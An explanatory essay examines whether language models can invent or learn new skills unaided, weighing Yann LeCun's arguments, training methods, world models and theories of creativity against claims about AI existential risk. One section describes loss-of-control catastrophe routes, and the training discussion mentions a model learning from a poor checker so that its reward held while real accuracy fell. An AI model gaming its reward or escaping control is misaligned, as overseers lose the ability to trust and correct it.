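# Can language models invent or learn new skills without human help, and what does the answer mean for AI existential risk?

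## Language models, human help and the argument about risk

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers disagree about whether these models can come up with anything new and whether they can learn a skill without people arranging the training. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, is the best-known researcher who thinks they fall short in both respects.

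The dispute over whether language models can invent or learn new skills without human help is partly about engineering. It has also become a dispute about safety, because some researchers argue that a machine cannot endanger humanity if it only recombines what people have written and learns only what people set out to teach it. This is an inability argument, which concludes that a system is safe because it lacks the abilities it would need to do the harm. Judging the argument takes some knowledge of how developers make the models and what "existential risk" means.

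### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather text on the scale of trillions of tokens, a token being a word or part of a word, and start with a network whose adjustable numbers, its weights, are random. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this with the token that did come next, and shifts the weights a little so that the right token would have been more likely. In symbols, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a Leiden University textbook, set it out, training pushes up the sum

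Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

over all positions i in the text, where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the network can use, and Θ stands for the weights. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers.

Predicting text well is hard. Even Tayyar Madabushi (2025), who is sceptical about language models' reasoning, says in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* that to write the next step of a recipe, a system needs something like an understanding of the earlier steps, the dish and the techniques involved.

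Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on training, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. The model may well respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

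Everything developers do after that is post-training. They usually begin with instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), in which they train the model on instructions paired with good responses so that it produces similar ones. Many then add preference tuning, in which people pick the better of two answers from the model, and training shifts the model towards the sort of answer they pick. A second neural network often stands in for the human judges during this training. Anthropic, which makes Claude, hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers in this way and to test its models for safety.

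In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code with tests. It makes several attempts. The program scores each one, and training makes the tokens in the more successful attempts more likely and those in the less successful ones less likely. No person has to show the model how to reach the answer, so it can find a method that appears in none of the demonstrations. Someone still has to supply the problems and the checker, and if the checker is poor, the model learns the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while accuracy on the real questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

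The stages can be repeated. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its step-by-step reasoning, started with a small round of imitation and then used reinforcement learning. They next did a second round of imitation on the best outputs of the model they had just trained, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

### In-context learning, scaling and agents

Once training stops, a model's weights stay fixed until the developer trains it again. The model can still learn, in a sense, while someone is using it. Suppose a user invents a code, writes out three words with their coded versions, and asks for the coded version of a fourth. A capable model will often get it right. This is in-context learning, which means doing a task from examples or descriptions in the prompt, with no change to the weights. A new conversation therefore starts without the code unless someone includes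 the examples again. Continual learning, by contrast, would mean that a model keeps what it learns from experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities.

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters (another name for weights), data and computing power without changing its basic design. Its effect on text prediction is remarkably regular. van Duijn and colleagues give a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to more than 400 trained models:

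loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Loss is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, the model that came out of that work, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of about 1.94 by the formula. Increasing N shrinks the middle term and increasing D shrinks the last one, both with diminishing returns. Scaling doesn't reduce the 1.69, because it is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is.

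A developer can use the formula to forecast a model's error before paying to train it, but not to predict which abilities the model will gain as the error falls. The argument about risk concerns those abilities. Models have also been improving in ways other than scaling in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

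A model on its own takes in text and puts out text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The harness, which many authors call scaffolding, assembles the prompt, passes the model's output to a tool such as a web browser or a code runner, feeds the result back in, and repeats this until the task is finished. The combination is an agent, which van Duijn and colleagues define as something that acts, observes the effects of its actions and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. A model might fail at a task alone but manage it inside a harness that lets it run code and read the error messages, so a claim that "language models cannot do X" should specify whether it means the model alone or the agent.

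### What existential risk means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be such a loss, even if everyone survived. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered.

People discussed existential risk from AI long before language models became part of the debate, but the models brought it to a much wider public. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun.

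People have proposed several ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The most relevant here is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Another is misuse, in which a person directs the system toward a harmful end, such as making a pathogen. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh adds a slower route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's institutions until they fail.

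### The argument in steps

People word the inability argument differently, and few state all of it. The full argument has four premises.

1. Language models cannot invent.
2. They cannot acquire skills without extensive human help.
3. Scaling will not change this.
4. A system without these abilities cannot threaten humanity.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik list an inability to learn beyond current human knowledge among the concerns about today's models (premise 1) and write that the models' learning is "outsourced" to human experts (premise 2). LeCun's case for a new approach, in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), amounts to premise 3. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), a press release on a study by researchers at Bath and the Technical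 University of Darmstadt, contains both premise 2 and premise 4. It also contains a version of premise 3, that larger models will write and follow instructions better but are highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills.

According to the press release, language models cannot "acquire new skills, meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity". Premise 4 is easy to miss there because only the word "meaning" expresses it. Unlike the other three premises, it is about what it takes to cause a catastrophe, which benchmark scores cannot settle. Experiments on language models can provide evidence about the others, which concern whether models invent, whether they learn alone and whether size helps.

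Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply the narrow conclusion that current language models are not an existential threat. Premise 3 extends this to larger models of the same design. If premise 1, 2 or 4 turned out to be false, the argument would no longer support the narrow conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. A model could be inventive and still be harmless for some other reason, such as weak planning or good safeguards.

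Some people go on to a wide conclusion, that concern about advanced AI is misplaced. The four premises do not reach that far. They describe language models as they are and as they would be if developers only made them bigger, whereas people who worry about advanced AI are mostly worried about systems that do not exist yet. Those later systems might be language models that developers have improved by some means other than size, for example with new kinds of post-training or a way of learning after deployment. They might also have a quite different design. Getting to the wide conclusion takes a fifth premise, roughly:

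5. No later system that people are likely to build will have the missing abilities, or at any rate none will have them soon enough to be worth preparing for.

Tayyar Madabushi accepts that a completely different technology might one day pose an existential risk, but says "there is currently no indication that this is likely or even possible". He therefore recommends that policymakers deal with existing harms such as fake news and leave hypothetical future risks alone. Iryna Gurevych, who led the study at Darmstadt, drew a more limited conclusion in the University of Bath's press release. She said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence does not support the supposed emergence of the complex thinking skills that people had linked to particular threats.

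LeCun's position makes the gap especially clear, because he cannot really rely on premise 5. He has called worries about AI's existential threat "complete B.S." because current AI is far from human-level intelligence. But he also thinks machines can reach that level through new architectures, such as ones that learn a model of the world from video, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a TechCrunch report. Since he expects other systems to gain the abilities that language models lack, the limits of language models cannot give him lasting reassurance. He needs another premise, perhaps that the abilities are a long way off or that people will know how to make the new systems safe.

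One can also consistently accept the narrow conclusion and reject the wide one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* took a similar position in February 2026, concluding that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, drew a sharper contrast in September 2026. He called the risk from existing models "low" but put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

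### Three senses of "cannot"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "cannot", which people use for at least three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that models cannot do something now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, listed independently carrying out multi-day projects among the things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. In November 2026 Anthropic released a model that can run ambiguous engineering work for days while coordinating hundreds of subagents, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The list may have been right when it was written, but a claim of this kind needs a date because it can become outdated within a year in this field.

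"Cannot by scaling" is a stronger claim. It means that more of the same will not produce the ability, though a change of method might. Verma gives the example of training a model to imitate a demonstrator. More demonstrations bring the model closer to the demonstrator's level but never past it, because the demonstrations define success in training. Rewarding the model for correct answers removes that ceiling, so the limit comes from the training method and may not apply to the same network trained another way.

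"Cannot in principle" means that no system of any design could do something. For example, no predictor, however large, can reliably name the winning numbers of a fair lottery from text printed before the draw, because that text doesn't contain the information.

The narrow conclusion is about current models, so premises 1 and 2 need only be "cannot now" claims to support it. Premise 3 is a "cannot by scaling" claim. Premise 5 would follow at once if machines could not, even in principle, invent or learn independently, but LeCun, for one, does not believe this. Without such an impossibility, premise 5 is a forecast about what people will build and when, and it has to be supported as a forecast. A list of language models' current mistakes can be part of the evidence but is not enough, since it is compatible both with a fix next year and with no fix for fifty years.

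## Yann LeCun's case against scaling language models

LeCun has long defended premise 3, that scaling will not give language models the missing abilities. He has also defended premise 1, though with a large exception since October 2026. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, including science. He also agrees that language models are useful and have a market. But when Gamble asked in *AI for the Real World* whether they will lead to human-level intelligence, LeCun answered, "Absolutely no."

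### From all new problems to the physical world

LeCun set out his programme in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He proposed a machine built around an internal world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. Such a machine could compare the likely results of several actions before taking one. He didn't expect existing models to gain this ability just by getting bigger.

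In May 2024, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said language models have "a very limited understanding of logic", according to Asiae's *Meta AI Chief*. He added that they do not understand the physical world, have no persistent memory and cannot plan hierarchically, that is, break a large goal into smaller ones.

LeCun made his broadest claim on the Big Technology podcast in March 2025. He told the host, Alex Kantrowitz, that nobody will reach human-level AI by "just scaling up LLMs" (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). Scaling might produce something that felt like having a PhD at your side, he said, but it would really be a system with a gigantic memory and good retrieval that could not invent solutions to new problems. Taken literally, this covers every kind of new problem, including unproved theorems.

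In a keynote in Seoul in October 2025, LeCun predicted that language models would be "obsolete within five years" because world models would replace them, The Financial News (2025) reported. He repeated the forecast in May 2026. This forecast differs from his claim about invention, since language models could become obsolete even if they were able to invent.

That December he debated Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a very simple rule produces complicated results if it runs long enough. According to The Decoder, he said that models could already solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and he saw no sign that progress was levelling off. LeCun granted that the models have superhuman knowledge in text form, but he objected that they have no grasp of physical reality. As an example, he said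 that no robot could clear a dinner table.

During 2026 LeCun conceded more about text but kept his objection about the physical world. In July, at the RAISE Summit in Paris, he said that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless" on real signals such as video or industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). In September he replied that his claim was "still true". On 12 October he spoke in Seoul again. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports him as saying that next-word prediction excels at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable than language. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he said AI can prove theorems. The clearest wording is in a Korean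 article, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), which reports him as saying that current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

So LeCun's claim about invention has narrowed. In March 2025 it covered all new problems, but by October 2026 it left out the two fields in which models had produced the most striking new results. He has not presented this as a retreat, and in one respect he is right not to, because the physical world was already on his list in May 2024. But he has dropped the part about logic and about new problems in general.

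In late November 2026, LeCun was still saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Meta's head of AI took a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude's help, as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*).

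LeCun's authority therefore no longer supports premise 1 of the inability argument unless the premise includes the same exception. He still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He also still fully supports premise 3, and he has four technical arguments for it.

### Whether text contains enough information

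LeCun often makes the first argument with a sum, which 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives in full. Developers train a large model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, close to all the text that is publicly available on the internet. A token takes about three bytes to store, so this comes to between 60 and 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second to the brain:

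16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

In four years, then, a child takes in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text, which would take a person half a million years to read. (The Decoder gives the rate of visual input as 20 megabytes per second, which doesn't fit its total of 10^14 bytes in the same sentence.) LeCun concludes that text contains only a small part of what there is to know, and that a system has to learn about the real world from something like sight.

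The two totals are about equal, so if quantity were what mattered, a language model should know roughly as much as a four-year-old. In most subjects it knows far more. The argument therefore has to be about the kind of information, which the totals don't measure. Bytes are also a poor unit for comparing the two, because most of what reaches the eye in one second is nearly the same as what reached it the second before, whereas people have already condensed their text to what they thought worth recording. One could reply that a system trained by prediction needs this repetition, because it learns from regularities. That may be right, but then the argument depends little on the number of terabytes.

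People born blind are another difficulty for LeCun's argument. They receive none of the visual data LeCun counts, yet they reach human intelligence. This is evidence against the idea that the volume of visual data makes the difference. Some sensory experience may still be necessary, since blind people have touch, hearing and a body to move around with.

Developers no longer train their leading models on text alone, so it is less clear what the argument applies to now. In Jo's report, LeCun says that today's models capture knowledge from text, images and video effectively but lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect. His objection is then to how the models learn from video, which is the starting point for his alternative.

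Only a fairly modest version of the first argument remains. A description of how to ride a bicycle leaves out most of what a rider knows, and more text of the same kind would leave it out too. This gives some reason to expect trouble with physical skills, but much less reason to expect it with mathematics, where people write down nearly everything that matters, or with other work done in text and code.

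### Fixed computation for each token

LeCun's second argument is about how much computation a model can do before it answers. In October 2024, he said in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024) that a language model turns an input into an output with "a fixed number of computational steps", whereas the number of steps in reasoning can vary with the difficulty of the problem.

This is correct for a single token. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce the token. In a standard model with 70 billion parameters, that takes roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The number hardly changes with the difficulty of the question, so a model that has to answer at once does about as much computation to name the winner of a complicated chess position as to complete "two plus two is".

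But a model can write out its working before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each token of working adds another pass through the network, and each pass takes in the text written so far, so the text also serves as a notepad. With 10,000 tokens of working, the same 70-billion-parameter model does about 1.4 quadrillion operations before it answers. A person who can't multiply two twenty-digit numbers mentally can do it on paper for much the same reason.

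A month before LeCun's remark, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to write out long reasoning of this kind. Developers have since trained models to use more tokens on harder problems. The number of operations per token is still roughly fixed, but LeCun's argument depended on the number per answer being fixed, and these models use more operations when they write longer answers.

This reply does not answer another of LeCun's objections. He thinks reasoning should happen "in an abstract continuous representation space" rather than in language, because that is how people reason. Writing each step as a token discards most of what the network has computed, and people don't seem to use words when they picture how to get a sofa round a corner. This could well make language models wasteful reasoners, but the waste only makes their reasoning more expensive, and developers have so far been willing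 to pay for it.

### Search

LeCun says that to solve a new problem, a system has to search through possible solutions, using one component to propose candidates and another to check them. He traces the idea to the 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver. They hoped it could solve any problem as long as someone could specify what counts as a solution, but it couldn't, because the number of candidates usually grows too fast as problems get larger. A travelling salesman looking for the shortest round trip has 181,440 routes to compare for 10 cities and about 60 million billion for 20.

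Search is therefore practical only if the component that proposes candidates is good enough to let the system ignore nearly all the possible ones. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use a neural network to score possible moves and explore only the promising ones. LeCun says in his conversation with Manyika that "there's no search in a pure LLM", because the model produces one token after another without comparing whole answers. In some systems, a language model writes many answers and a second network picks the best. LeCun calls this "a very primitive form" of search and says these systems are no longer pure language models.

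That last remark makes the argument partly a matter of definition. If a language model stops being one when developers add a component that rates its answers, then language models can't search, but the conclusion doesn't apply to many of the systems people use. The inability argument is about what such systems could do in the world, so it matters little whether the search happens inside the network or in its harness.

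Some search also seems to happen in the model's own text. A chain of thought can try one approach, run into a contradiction, and try another. Nobody has to program this, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours whatever reasoning tends to end in a correct answer. The search is clumsy compared with AlphaGo's, but a model trained on a lot of mathematics is a good source of candidates to try, which the General Problem Solver lacked.

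Checking the outputs is the harder part. LeCun points out that "you can run and check" programs and mathematical proofs, so a system can rate itself on them, but a person has to judge most other outputs. This seems to explain the exception he made in Seoul better than the reason he gave there. It is hard to call research mathematics predictable when nobody had predicted the proofs. In both mathematics and software, though, a machine can try a thousand ideas and find out with little effort which of them work.

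If that is right, what language models can do will depend on which tasks have results that can be checked easily and reliably. A better simulator or an automated laboratory could extend their abilities without any change to the design of the model.

### Errors that accumulate

The fourth argument is the most mathematical, and LeCun put it on his lecture slides in 2023. A model produces its answer one step at a time. Suppose it goes wrong at each step with probability *e*, independently of the other steps, and that a single error ruins the answer. The probability that *n* steps are all correct is then

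(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is 37% for *n* = 100, 0.7% for *n* = 500 and 0.004% for *n* = 1,000. On these assumptions, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong however small *e* is, and a better model only increases the length at which this happens. Raising the chance at *n* = 500 to 95% would require cutting the error rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000.

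The arithmetic is sound, but it changes a great deal if something checks the steps. Suppose a checker catches a fraction *c* of the wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, and that the model retries whenever the checker objects. An attempt then ends in one of three ways:

- The step is correct and goes through, with probability 1 − *e*.
- The step is wrong and the checker catches it, with probability *ec*, so the model tries again.
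- The step is wrong and the checker misses it, with probability *e*(1 − *c*).

The model keeps trying until something goes through, so the probability that the step it ends up with is wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*)

For *e* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.99 this is 0.0001 / 0.9901, or about 0.000101. The chance of getting all 500 steps right is (1 − 0.000101)⁵⁰⁰, which is about 95%. The cost is tiny, at about five extra attempts over the whole task. The result depends heavily on how good the checker is:

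| Share of wrong steps caught | Chance that all 500 steps are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% |

A checker that sometimes rejects correct steps does little harm. If it rejects one correct step in ten, the model needs about 560 attempts instead of 505, and the chance of success falls by less than a percentage point.

A model can reread its chain of thought and correct a wrong sign, which the simple formula does not allow for. Not every token has to be right either, since a clumsy word in the middle of a calculation doesn't spoil the result. Long chains of thought can therefore succeed far more often than the formula implies. But a model that misinterprets a problem the first time may well misinterpret it again when checking, and repeat the mistake.

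Using several models helps less than one might hope, for the same reason. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes giving promising arguments to two or three other models and asking them to find the flaw. He finds their objections useful, but he doesn't treat their agreement as settling anything, because their errors are not independent. Two checkers that each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99% if their blind spots were unrelated, and the 500-step task in the table would succeed 95% of the time. If their blind spots were identical, the second checker would add nothing and the success rate would stay at 60%.

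A proof checker does much better. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so precisely that a program can test every step against the rules of logic. The checker catches close to 100% of errors, so the length of the proof hardly matters. The Riemann proof took up 17 million lines of Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Without checking, if each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about 1 in 24 million. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers, which accepted every step.

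Even a perfect proof checker only stops the model from building on a false step. The model still has to come up with true steps that advance the proof. The checker also doesn't help if somebody has written down the wrong theorem to prove.

LeCun's formula fairly describes a system that never checks its earlier steps, and it described language models better in 2023 than it does now. It still applies fairly well where checks are poor or mistakes can't be undone. A failed software test wastes only a few seconds, but a robot that drops a glass can't try the step again with the same glass, so predicting an action's likely effects beforehand would help it a great deal.

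### Joint embedding predictive architectures

LeCun intends his alternative to supply that knowledge. He had spent at least ten years trying to get machines to predict video, hoping they would learn how the world works, and was surprised when the approach succeeded with text first. He thinks this happened because of what the system has to predict in each case.

A language model can give a probability to every candidate for the next token because there are perhaps only 100,000 of them. The next frame of a video has far too many possibilities to list. Even a black-and-white frame of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, could take about 10^24,000 different forms. Most of the variation is also unimportant. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and if a system has to predict every leaf correctly, much of its training will go toward something it can't learn.

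In a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, the system doesn't try to predict the frame. One network, the encoder, turns what the camera sees into a representation, a list of numbers that can leave details out. A second network, the predictor, takes the representation of the present and predicts the representation of what comes later. If *x* is the present observation, *y* the later one and *a* an action taken in between, training tries to make this error small:

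‖ Pred(Enc(*x*), *a*) − Enc(*y*) ‖²

The encoder and the predictor learn together, so the encoder can drop whatever the predictor cannot predict, such as the leaves. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and ignores the position and speed of individual molecules. He thinks choosing what to ignore is the root of science and probably of intelligence.

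The system can reach zero prediction error without learning anything if its encoder gives the same output for every input. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty in training a JEPA. One remedy is to add a penalty when the representations of different inputs become too similar.

Once the system has a predictor that takes actions into account, it can plan. Someone gives it a picture of the desired result, and the encoder turns the picture into a representation. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is as close as possible to that representation. This search, which LeCun thinks language models lack, is over representations rather than words.

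Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, shows how far this work had progressed while LeCun was there. According to the abstract, which Language Log reprints, the researchers first trained the system on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it what a robot arm's movements do. It could then pick up and place objects with arms in two laboratories, without data from either laboratory, task-specific training or reward.

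This is evidence for LeCun's approach, because 62 hours is very little and the robots were in places the system had never seen. But the task was simple, and the other results were more mixed. V-JEPA 2 beat earlier specialised models on a test of predicting what a person will do next in a kitchen, but its score of 39.7 means roughly that the right action was among its five best guesses 40% of the time.

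The researchers also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the combined system set records at the time on several video question-answering tests. Later systems could also combine a world model with a language model, so LeCun's programme could succeed completely without making language models obsolete.

### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and then founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to build world models. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, announced in March 2026. In early June it had about a dozen people and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and its research plan would take years. LeCun now has a large financial interest in being right about language models, which is a reason to look more closely at his arguments than at his confidence. However, he held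 much the same view for years while working at Meta, which was building language models.

Most of the public evidence comes from research papers by LeCun and his collaborators. In late May 2026 his circle released two. One gave a mathematical proof about what a JEPA learns, though its guarantees depend heavily on how the model is trained. The other, a benchmark, found that current world models are brittle. On 29 October LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which, they say, a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). If it holds up, the result supports the view that size is a poor substitute for the right kind of training. It does not show whether the small model could use that picture to do anything difficult.

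The company has said little about its progress. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article from September, names AMI Labs as an example of a developer that is keeping its advances secret. This seems to conflict with LeCun's views on research. He told Manyika that unpublished work isn't research, because people who keep their results secret can fool themselves. So outsiders currently have far more evidence about what language models can and can't do than about the systems that are supposed to replace them by 2030.

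## What counts as inventing something new

Premise 1 of the inability argument is that language models cannot invent. People made similar claims about computers before anyone had built one. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

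Lovelace meant that a person had to supply the engine's method. In the same notes, she pointed out that the engine could compute values nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew which operations to carry out.

### Turing's replies

The computing pioneer Alan Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could think for themselves, but this did not show that such machines were impossible. Turing also answered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never do anything "really new". He replied that people cannot be certain their own original work did not come from what they were taught or from following well-known principles. Ruling out any result that depends on learning from others would rule out nearly everything people have done.

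Turing also said that machines often took him by surprise. He was partly joking about his own careless calculations, but he also had a serious point about logic. People tend to assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences, so they see no merit in working the consequences out. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its next output from the earlier ones. A machine can follow its instructions exactly and still produce something its programmer didn't know.

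The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls it "peculiar" that Turing turned a question about originating something new into one about surprise. The criticism is fair, because a roll of the dice can surprise people without being an invention, and a new proof of something everyone already believed may surprise nobody.

Turing's discussion of learning machines answers Lovelace's objection better. If a machine changes through experience, its programmer no longer supplies every method it uses. This is true of language models because nobody writes the rules that end up in their weights. So the modern form of the objection is that the methods come from the people who wrote the training text.

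### Boden's distinctions

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas. She distinguished two meanings of "novel". An idea is psychologically new if it is new to whoever had it, and historically new if nobody had ever had it before. A child who notices unaided that adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square number has had a psychologically new idea, though the ancient Greeks already knew it.

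Boden also described three ways of getting to a new idea:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity stays within an accepted way of thinking, such as a chemical theory or a style of painting, and finds things in it that nobody had found.
- Transformational creativity changes one of the rules of that way of thinking, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

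Boden's example of transforming a set of rules is the structure of benzene. The rule was that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped it when he proposed that benzene is a ring, and chemists spent many years exploring what followed. Boden admits that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming. Even a trivial change of rule allows something that was not possible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was fundamental.

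In 2009 she thought combination was the hardest of the three for AI. A computer could produce new combinations "until kingdom come", but it lacked the broad knowledge that lets a person throw out the worthless ones. Pretraining on trillions of tokens gives a model much of that knowledge, so language models have probably reduced this obstacle more than the others.

Boden also questions how much credit the BACON programs deserve for recovering Kepler's third law and Ohm's law from experimental data. Their programmers had told them to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. She thinks the original scientists' greater achievement was to ask whether the world followed mathematical patterns at all. A system can therefore find an answer that is new to it, or even to history, without deserving credit for the question.

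### Retrieval, interpolation and lucky search

A reasonable definition for testing premise 1 is that a system invents when it produces a result that is correct or otherwise valuable, that nobody had before, and that it reached by narrowing down the possibilities itself. Combinational, exploratory and transformational results can all meet this definition, as different kinds of invention.

Retrieval doesn't count as inventing under this definition because somebody already had the result. The model may retrieve it from its weights or from a web page it finds with a search tool. A model can also retrieve part of an answer and work out the rest, so the definition has to be applied to the part claimed to be new.

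Interpolation means filling in between known examples, as when someone reads a value off a curve drawn through measured points. Critics sometimes say that language models only interpolate. The word has a clear meaning for a curve, but it becomes slippery when each example consists of thousands of numbers. Suppose a system has seen 1,000 random examples of a single number. A new one will fall between the smallest and the largest with probability 999/1,001, or 99.8%. If each example instead consists of 10,000 independent numbers, the chance that a new example falls within the known range on all of them is

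(999 / 1,001)^10,000 ≈ 0.000000002

or about 1 in 500 million. Real data are far from independent, so this exaggerates, but it shows that almost any new case can lie outside the examples in some respect. "Interpolation" is more useful as a name for small variations, such as solving a textbook exercise with the numbers changed. These are usually too obvious to be valuable as inventions, even if nobody has written down that exact exercise.

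Lucky search is harder to separate from invention, because a program that tries enough candidates against a reliable checker will sometimes find something new. The difference is how much the system narrowed the search. If a proof has ten steps, and only one of 20 plausible moves works at each step, blind guessing would need about 20^10 attempts, or 10 trillion. A system that finds the proof in 1,000 attempts has cut that number by a factor of 10 billion. The narrowing must come from what the system has learned or works out as it goes, but what it has learned may include the proof itself.

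Some searches fall in between. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex that used an evolutionary method, random changes followed by selection, to design electronic oscillators. One of the circuits was a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Selection had narrowed the search, though neither the team nor the method was aimed at producing a radio.

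### The October 2025 Erdős episode

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, many of them in obscure papers. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that lists them as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) reports that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper with a solution, and that GPT-5 had found such papers.

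In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a 2025 collection, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that they had told GPT-5 to search for published solutions. It gave them references, which were generally accurate. It was people who claimed that the solutions were new. Olson (2025) was therefore unfair to write, in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

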